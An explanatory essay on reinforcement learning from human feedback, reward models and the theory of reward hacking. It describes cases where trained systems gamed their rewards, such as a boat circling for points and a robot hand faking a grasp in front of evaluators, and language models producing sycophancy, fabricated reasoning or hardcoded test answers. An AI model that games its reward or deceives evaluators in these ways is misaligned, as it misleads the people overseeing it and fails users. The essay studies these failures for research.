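# Can a Learned Reward Be Trusted to Say What Designers Want?

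## Rewards, learned rewards and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers long used it mainly for games and robots. It is now also a standard stage in making chatbots and other language models, where the reward often comes from a second model trained on human judgments. People disagree about how far such a reward can be trusted, because trained systems have repeatedly scored well without doing what their designers meant.

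### States, actions, policies and returns

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 at every step when the temperature is within 2° of the target, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly, but after many trials the thermostat might settle on the sensible rule of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

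The return is the total reward that a policy collects, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Suppose the room starts at 65°, gains 2° per step with the heater on and loses 2° with it off. Under the rule just given, the first six temperatures are 65, 67, 69, 71, 69 and 71. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the undiscounted return is 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward at step t (counting from zero) shrinks by a factor of 0.9^t, and the return comes to 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59, or about 2.79. In symbols, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

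J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. A policy's regret is the amount by which its return falls short of the best achievable return.

Nothing in this procedure supplies the reward. Someone has to, and for a thermostat one line of code will do.

### Fitting a reward to human choices

For other tasks, people can easily recognise success but struggle to define it as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be some function of a robot's sensor readings, and a simple function would often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. In the paper's method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one,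 calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to assign numbers that account for these choices. The policy trains on those numbers because asking a person at every step would take far too much human time. In the paper's experiments, people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's account of this joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that learned to backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The robot trained on that reward did flip, but much less elegantly.

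The link between numbers and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 4 in A's favor gives 98%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a less expected choice changes the network more.

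Christiano and colleagues liken the learned reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The predicted probability that a person will prefer one option therefore never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap in reward.

Comparisons between outputs can identify only differences in reward, because adding 100 to the rewards of both outputs leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress this limit in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. A high score means that an output would probably beat the alternatives people saw, which is a weaker claim than saying it is good.

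Preference data also leaves out why a person chose one answer over another. In the survey's running example, someone asks two language models who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, which is more accurate, longer and more cautious, but the label doesn't record which of these qualities led to the choice. A reward model fitted to many such pairs could end up rewarding any mixture of the three.

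### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human choices and then trains a policy to maximise the reward that model predicts. For a language model, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply, so an episode usually lasts a single step and there are no later rewards to discount.

The standard recipe starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Engineers first train it on examples of instructions with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. People then compare pairs of its replies, and engineers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model writes replies to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and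 a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the basic version of this step, no person reads the replies. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT inherited, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

The reward model was trained on replies from the starting model, but the last step is meant to change those replies. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score text less and less like its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Its errors on this text may not cancel out, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including replies that the reward model overrates. Lambert sketches the usual curve, in which the reward model's score keeps climbing while quality on independent tests peaks and then declines. This is called overoptimisation. It differs from ordinary overfitting,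 where a model memorises its training examples, because the policy really has improved at what the metric measures, but the metric is a flawed measure of quality.

The commonest safeguard is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before the last step. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is one of many works that subtract it directly from the reward:

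r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy, which is the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over replies drawn from π. If a prompt has only two possible replies, and the reference policy gives each a 50% chance while the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If the reference policy had given the favoured reply only a 1% chance, the same 90% would bring a divergence of 3.8, about ten times as large. The penalty is therefore heaviest for replies that the reference policy would almost never have written, which are the ones the reward model has had the least chance to learn about. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

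The penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so it penalizes an excellent reply exactly as much as an absurd one if the starting model was equally unlikely to produce either. Raising β keeps the policy where the reward model is more reliable, but it also limits how much training can improve on the starting model. Liu and colleagues note that tuning β can materially affect how the final model behaves. Another safeguard is to gather new comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training, and developers of language models do it in rounds.

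By 2026 RLHF had become one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program that checks the answer or runs the code against tests, instead of a reward model. Someone still has to choose the check, and passing it may not be all that the designers wanted.

### The objective, the reward and the trained system

What designers want, what the reward measures and what the trained system does are easily confused. The designers' objective is whatever the people building the system want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward is a function, handwritten or learned, that produces numbers during training. The system pursues the outcomes that its behaviour reliably steers toward. These are a property of the trained policy, so one has to examine the policy to identify them.

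In the thermostat example, what the household wants, the reward and the learned policy can all differ. If the household wants to be comfortable but the temperature sensor hangs in a sunny window, the reward can be perfect while the people at the other end of the room are cold. The learned policy contains only a rule about when to heat, not the reward, so if the household later changed the target in the reward function to 60° without further training, the thermostat would go on heating to 70°.

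Experiments on code-writing models try to measure the same separation. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trains a language model on its score from one set of tests and uses a second set, withheld during training, to represent the intended task. A solution counts as a hack if it scores above one threshold on the first set and below another on the second. The study also examines whether the model has learned to judge whether its own solutions are correct, predict what the training tests will accept, and identify a way to exploit the difference. A model that can recognise a wrong solution and predict that the tests will pass it differs from one that simply makes mistakes, though both may receive the same reward.

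The second set of tests serves as what is usually called the true reward, the function that represents the designers' objective in a proof or a simulation. The score that the model trains on is called a proxy reward. Outside the laboratory, designers seldom have a true reward to consult. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) extends the point to everyday use, where a user's prompt leaves out part of what the user has in mind, such as requirements that seemed too obvious to state and options that the user had already ruled out.

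### Reward hacking under a written and a learned reward

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that serve the designers' objective badly. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase to mean much the same thing (behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome). They had collected around 60 examples by then. Skalse and colleagues later gave a precise definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which depends on whether proxy return can rise while true return falls.

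The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and trained a system to maximise it. The boat ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored 20% higher on average than human players.

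That score was also higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally. The training had not failed, because circling was better than racing under the written reward, and nothing in that reward would have pushed a stronger learning algorithm back to the track. The score had probably looked like a fair measure because human players mostly want to race, and among people who are racing, those who hit more targets may well be playing better. Krakovna and colleagues trace the fault to rewarding steps toward a goal, which can change which policy is best.

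OpenAI suggested at the time that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. That is plausible, since anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. But OpenAI also warned in the same post that a reward computed by a neural network could have unnatural regions of high reward, and six months later it reported that an agent had hacked a learned reward.

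A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The hand moved between the camera and the object, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp. Even a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would have reproduced their mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. Without those lines, more comparisons from the same view would presumably have reinforced the mistake. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a learned reward can also go wrong when every human judgment is right, if the reward model generalises poorly to behaviour outside its training data.

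Language models have their own forms of reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness, fabricated reasoning and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Lambert adds a cruder form, in which the model repeats rare words or word fragments that score well because of some quirk in the reward model's training.

The same method produced both the backflip and the sham grasp, and designers could not have told the two apart from a high reward-model score alone. Should designers treat a learned reward as a specification for the system to maximise, or only as a training aid whose results they must check?

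## Arguments for and against treating the reward as the goal

In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat the reward as the definition of the task. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents the idea behind this, the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the system receives over time.

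Sutton and Barto argue that designers should use the reward to communicate what they want and leave the system to work out how to achieve it. A robot that loses 1 point for every step it spends in a maze does best by getting out quickly, and one that gains a point for each empty soda can does best by collecting cans. A chess program should gain its point only for winning. They warn that if designers also rewarded it for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture pieces but lose the game.

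The hypothesis is only about what rewards can express, not whether designers can find the right reward for a given task. Sutton and Barto assume that a system learns to maximise whatever reward it gets. Other researchers have challenged each of these points.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

The standard reward in reinforcement learning is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

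One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. Picture a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and switches on either a red or a blue lamp in each. The designers want the rooms to differ. They accept red-blue and blue-red, and reject red-red and blue-blue. Let a and b be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and c and d the rewards for red and blue in the second. One round then earns:

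- red-blue: a + d
- blue-red: b + c
- red-red: a + c
- blue-blue: b + d

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can put both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 sets at a time. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets that had a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This is a difficulty for a reward model that has to work in many settings.

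Giving the system a better memory often solves the problem. If the robot's state includes the colour of the last lamp, a reward of 1 for changing colour is enough. Designers who will settle for one exact policy don't need the extra memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that they can give +1 whenever the system does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But to write that reward, they would already have to know the right action in every state. This reward also penalises all wrong actions equally, and how a reward ranks imperfect policies matters because training usually ends with one.

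The lamp problem also arises with language models. A reward model normally scores each reply separately, so it cannot represent a preference about how replies to different prompts relate. Designers might accept a chatbot that jokes about politicians of both parties, and also one that declines to joke about either, but not one that jokes about only one party. The same sum, with prompts in place of rooms and replies in place of lamps, shows that no reward that scores replies separately can capture this preference.

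Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
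- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse option there is always some gamble that is exactly as good as a middling one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same extra step in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a fixed discount for that step.

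Together, these conditions guarantee that the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The lamp task violates the last condition.

Bowling and colleagues show that a reasonable goal can violate the independence axiom if it sets a hard limit on some average quantity. In an invented example, a taxi owner wants as many fares as possible but allows no more than 1 collision per 100 days on average. Careful driving brings 10 fares a day and 1 collision per 100 days. Fast driving brings 15 fares a day and 2 collisions per 100 days, so the owner prefers careful driving. Now suppose the taxi stays parked on a random half of days. Fast driving then averages 1 collision per 100 days, which is within the limit, and still brings in more fares, so the owner prefers fast driving. Independence rules out this reversal because the parked days are the same in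 both cases.

The owner could put a price on collisions and trade them off against fares, though many people would hesitate to do that with safety. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals whose values people cannot compare or put on a common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines further problems with goals that are sensitive to risk and goals about what a system could do rather than what it does.

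### The case for learning the reward

Where a suitable reward exists, designers still have to find it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning it from users with a reward model. They also argued briefly that the right reward exists. In principle, designers could reward the system every few steps if its history so far belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves as the user intends. Any policy that is optimal for this reward behaves as intended. This reward avoids the lamp problem because it depends on the whole history, but the argument doesn't show how to find the set.

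Proponents of learned rewards assume, among other things, that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They reason that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning already handles concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog. Some intentions may have no exact definition, in which case designers have to learn them.

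Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, people find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. A spectator can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves decided it. Similarly, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. They admit exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving it. They think that asking for an explanation as well makes judging the easier task again.

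If judging results is easier than producing them, a learned reward can help a system exceed human performance. A system trained on demonstrations doesn't typically do much better than the people who gave them, whereas a reward model only has to recognise a better result. Leike and colleagues wanted to allow for solutions like move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played to turn a game in its favour and which no human would have recommended. However, the rules of Go determined who won, so the example shows what a good reward makes possible but is little evidence of whether a learned one would be good enough.

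Some outcomes are too complex for a person to judge alone. For these, Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modelling, in which systems trained on easier tasks help the person judge the next system. For instance, someone training a system to write fantasy novels could have assistants summarise the plot and check how the characters develop. The researchers left open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up from one round to the next.

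"Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" is optimistic but guarded about reward hacking. If a system exploits an error in the reward model, a better reward model fixes the problem in principle. The paper calls the question of whether this works in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Reward models had worked in Atari games and simulated motor control, but in one Atari experiment an agent trained against a frozen reward model learned to exploit it, so that the model's score rose while the game score collapsed. The paper's main remedy is to collect fresh human judgments throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues had done.

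The argument relies heavily on the assumption that a task is easier to judge than to perform. That assumption is too weak to support it, because people can still misjudge a task that is easier to judge than to perform. The evaluators who approved the robot hand's sham grasp surely found watching a video easier than controlling a hand, but they made a mistake that the policy could exploit. A system that maximises a reward needs judges who are reliable on whatever behaviour training produces, including behaviour that looks good for the wrong reasons.

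### Learned rewards as training aids

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) were much less hopeful in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They remark that people in reinforcement learning often take for granted that the goal is to maximise some reward, and that researchers disagree about what the reward is for. Some use it to specify a narrow task, while others hope to encode broad human values in it.

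Suppose designers want to reward a dishwashing robot only for clean dishes and trust it not to do anything terrible along the way. They also care about the glasses, the water bill and anyone standing in the kitchen. If the true reward covers everything they care about, a reward for clean dishes is only a proxy for it. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all possible policies, any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward will reverse the order of some pair, unless the proxy is constant and therefore useless. The designers must therefore either put their broad values into the reward, which Skalse and colleagues think may be intractably hard, or accept that the robot could earn reward at the expense of those values.

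This leads the team to suggest that alternatives to maximising a reward may be more promising:

- Imitation learning trains a system to copy demonstrations. There is no reward to exploit, but designers lose much of the chance to go beyond human performance.
- Constrained reinforcement learning maximises a reward subject to limits on other quantities, like the taxi's collision rate. Designers still have to think of the right quantities.
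- A quantilizer chooses at random among the better-scoring actions of a reference policy, say the top 10%, instead of taking the single best. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. An action that the reference policy takes once in a million times stays at or below once in 100,000, however highly the proxy scores it.
- Incentive management means analysing what a training set-up would encourage a system to do, and changing the set-up where the answer is unwelcome.

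Skalse and colleagues recommend treating learned rewards as aids for learning a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and then validating the policy before deploying it. The training run might look exactly the same as one that treats the reward as a specification, but a high score would no longer count as evidence that the system does what its designers want. It would show only that the optimisation worked, so designers would need other grounds for trusting the policy.

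The team also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the proof. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if its only fault is to undervalue some excellent behaviour that training would never come across. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that the reward would give it no credit for doing so. The proof rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't estimate how often hacking happens. A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and the team noted in 2022 that developers had usually avoided it with some care.

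If designers keep retraining until a policy passes their validation tests, they are selecting policies by test score, and the tests become another proxy reward. Validation is most informative when the tests play no part in training and can catch errors that the reward model misses. Leike and colleagues also wanted testing and other checks before users trusted an agent, so the two teams disagree less about practice than about how much a better reward model can achieve.

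### Whether a trained system wants reward

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target". He meant that a system trained on a reward need not end up pursuing it, even if the reward is perfect. Leike and colleagues had allowed for this gap but described it mainly as a failure of training, caused for example by too little exploration, whereas Turner thinks it is the normal result.

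He starts from what the reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the family to which the usual RLHF algorithms belong, each action leads to this update:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α is a small step size and G is the return that followed the action. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. G determines how far θ moves in that direction, and a negative G moves it the opposite way. The network need not receive G as an input. On Turner's reading, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward.

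Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing things like the positions of the trash and the bin, so the updates strengthen those computations. Turner sees no reason why the robot should seize the button if it later learns that the button exists and what it does, since training has strengthened the habit of dealing with trash rather than an interest in the button.

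One argument for treating reward as the goal is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing humans who care mainly about it. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things.

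Another objection cites theorems proving that some algorithms will find the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that these theorems assume the system tries everything often enough, which no real system will do, because trying some things would destroy it. Critics have a better case with systems that plan by searching for actions with a high predicted reward. These systems do aim at reward, and Turner restricts his main claim to policy-gradient methods. He has also conceded that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the outset. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

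As with the thermostat, the reward stops affecting a policy once training ends. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that discusses Turner's claim, points out that feedback keeps changing an agent that, like a person, continues to learn while it acts.

Turner's claim therefore doesn't depend on rewards being inaccurate. Even a perfect reward for tidying could produce a robot that has learned to put small objects in bins, which would cause trouble in a house where small objects are not trash. Conversely, a reward with a serious loophole could produce a good robot if the robot never found the loophole during training. In a later essay, summarised in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), Turner criticised the plan of capturing what people want in a training objective and then getting the system to care about nothing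 else. He argued that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. He would have designers choose rewards according to the behaviour those rewards build up, without requiring that they be safe to maximise.

Reward hacking by language models seems to count against Turner's account, because the models appear to be pursuing reward. Turner replies that the term covers two behaviors. A system might try to raise its reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible value. Or it might find an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, for instance by writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. He thinks nearly all observed cases are of the second kind, which fits his account because training strengthened whatever made the tests pass. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to give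 a system a choice between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. If the system reliably took the reward across many kinds of task, that would be evidence against Turner's account. A model's written statement that it wants a high reward is weak evidence, because the model could be repeating a phrase from its training text or using "reward" to mean doing well.

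The distinction is sound but only partly reassuring. The CoastRunners boat would have circled the lagoon instead of finishing the race whether or not its policy contained anything like a desire for points. Turner's argument also doesn't answer Skalse and colleagues, since training can strengthen an exploit as easily as a good habit. But if he is right, a flaw in the reward has no effect until the policy happens on behaviour that exploits it, and from then on each reward makes that behaviour more likely. Designers would then have to watch what the policy tries during training, as well as how accurate the reward is.

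## Proofs about when a proxy reward is safe to maximise

Nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through. Skalse and colleagues therefore asked when a proxy would be safe whatever the policy tried. Their definition compares two rewards over a set of policies. The rewards are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

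Here J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and changing the policy to raise the proxy return never lowers the true return. An unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to policies that differ in true return.

Two kinds of proxy pass this test automatically. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it never reverses the true reward's ordering of two policies, but it is useless for training. An equivalent reward puts all policies in the same order as the true reward, as when every number in the true reward is doubled. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any proxy in between also passes, such as one that is simpler than the true reward but still safe.

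### The cleaning robot

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and the return is the sum of the rewards for the cleaned rooms. The true reward is 1 for each room, written [1, 1, 1].

Suppose the designers leave out the kitchen and use the proxy [1, 1, 0]. To raise its proxy return, the robot has to clean more rooms out of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least 1 to the true return. It can lose at most 1 by no longer cleaning the kitchen. The true return may stay the same but can't fall, so this proxy is unhackable.

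If the designers leave out the bedroom as well, the proxy is [1, 0, 0], which is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward.

Rounding can be safe or unsafe too. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, 2 to 1, when their true values are 2.5 and 3. Roughly, designers can leave out details if the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail they keep. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for checking this in general. Designers have to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, which requires knowing the true reward.

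If the robot can randomise, the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. One policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and scores 0.6 by both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen for certain, and scores 0.5 by the proxy and 1.5 by the true reward. The first policy therefore has the higher proxy return but the lower true return. The proxy was safe before only because its return had to rise by a whole room at a time. Randomising lets the robot raise it by 0.1 while giving up the kitchen.

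### Why every imperfect proxy fails for randomising policies

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. Stochastic policies choose their actions according to probabilities.

The proof is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. For the cleaning robot, the best policy under both rewards is to clean everything and the worst is to clean nothing. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a third of the highest true return but none of the highest proxy return. A policy that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing has a lower true return than cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 against 1) but a higher proxy return (0.33 against 0). The same argument works whenever a policy's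 return is a different fraction of the way from worst to best under the two rewards. Choosing the best policy with a probability between those fractions, and the worst otherwise, gives a policy that ranks above the original under one reward and below it under the other. If two rewards are unhackable, every policy must therefore have the same fraction under both, which makes the rewards equivalent.

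Most policies in reinforcement learning have no such memory and choose afresh in each state. In a hallway, tossing one coin between "always go left" and "always go right" takes a robot to one end, but tossing a coin at every step leaves it wandering about. For these policies, the proof uses visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count:

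J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

We can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The cleaning robot needs only three coordinates, which are the probabilities of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Because the return is linear in the visit counts, all policies with the same true return lie on a plane, and so do all policies with the same proxy return.

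If a policy gives every action some chance, small changes to its action probabilities can move it to any nearby point. When the two planes through the policy's point cross, they divide the space around it into four wedges. In one wedge, the true return is higher than at the point and the proxy return is lower. The policy can move into that wedge, so the rewards are hackable. When the planes coincide, linearity makes them coincide at every other point too, so the two rewards tie exactly the same policies. They must then order all policies either in the same way or in exactly opposite ways, and opposite orders are hackable.

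The argument needs only a small region in which the action probabilities can vary freely, so it also covers the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best return and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies if designers assume that training will end with a good policy or one that hardly randomises.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently. If some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, then making that change and its opposite gives two policies that the returns rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists, the two returns always improve in the same direction, and the paper proves that they then rank all policies identically. This proof doesn't require linearity, so the theorem also applies to systems that train inside a learned simulation of the world. Even if the reward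 is perfect, the simulation can rank two policies in the wrong order.

### Finite sets of policies

If only finitely many policies are possible, some useful proxy is almost always unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved this by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. This reverses the ranking of the policies, and two policies must tie before they can swap places. At the first such tie, the changed reward ranks some policies equally that the true reward ranked differently, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it can serve as the proxy.

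*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the original theorem by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Suppose a robot can clean the attic with probability 0, 0.5 or 1 and can do nothing else. Every reward then favours more cleaning, favours less or ties all three policies, so no proxy can tie just two of them. Such cases are easy to exclude, and the correction does not change the main conclusions.

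Skalse and colleagues also studied a stricter kind of proxy, which they call a simplification. It reverses none of the true reward's preferences, keeps all of its ties and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2] because it only ignores differences between rooms. But [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], although it only drops a term, because it breaks the true reward's tie between the attic alone and the kitchen alone.

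If no two policies in a finite set tie under the true reward, a non-trivial simplification always exists, but if some do tie, there may be none. Making a few policies tie can also force all of them to tie. In one environment with two states and two actions, any reward that ties three of the four deterministic policies also ties the fourth.

These results establish that a safe proxy exists, but designers who don't know the true reward cannot identify it. Training also rarely involves a finite set of policies, because a neural network's action probabilities change in small steps and language models usually sample their words at random. The finite case better describes choosing among a few finished systems than training one.

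### Proxies that leave out part of the objective

The theorem doesn't distinguish between reversed pairs that involve a trivial loss and those that involve a disaster. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a result about how bad the outcome can be, under stronger assumptions.

In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and their utility (the true reward) rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The proxy also rises with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. A robot then keeps changing the world to push the proxy toward its maximum.

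If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the levels of these four attributes, and the squares of the levels cannot sum to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

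Suppose the floors are zero and the four levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system moves resources toward revenue and engagement, the levels may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility is 20. But the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is only 14.1. Along this path, the proxy rises from 2 to 10 to 14.1, while utility first rises and then falls below its starting point.

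The reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In this example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level, so it is 0.5 at a level of 1, 0.1 at 5 and 0.07 at 7. At the start, resources add far more utility when spent on revenue than on diversity. Once all four levels reach 5, any further transfer lowers total utility.

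With floors at zero, the loss is modest. The main theorem concerns an omitted attribute that can fall much further. For any chosen level of utility, if the attribute's floor is low enough, pushing the proxy to its limit eventually drives utility below that level. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation, provided that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns for every attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough to meet this requirement.

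The result depends heavily on competition between the attributes. A cleaning robot with time for all three rooms has no reason to neglect the kitchen under [1, 1, 0], though it has no reason to clean it either. With time for only two rooms, it would leave the kitchen dirty. The theorem also assumes complete optimisation. In the example, stopping halfway would have left everyone better off than at the start, but one can't tell from the proxy's value where to stop.

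Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that two changes to the model can help. One is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that a suitable proxy rises exactly as much as utility. This is hard in practice because the designers would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it always contains the most sensitive attributes. Each round then raises utility, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the robot can be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of community well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. If people combine the two remedies, putting the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy while the robot leaves the others alone, the process converges on the best possible state,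 which in the example is 5, 5, 5 and 5. The people updating the proxy don't need to write down the whole objective, but they must be able to tell which attributes matter most as things change.

### Reversals that do little harm

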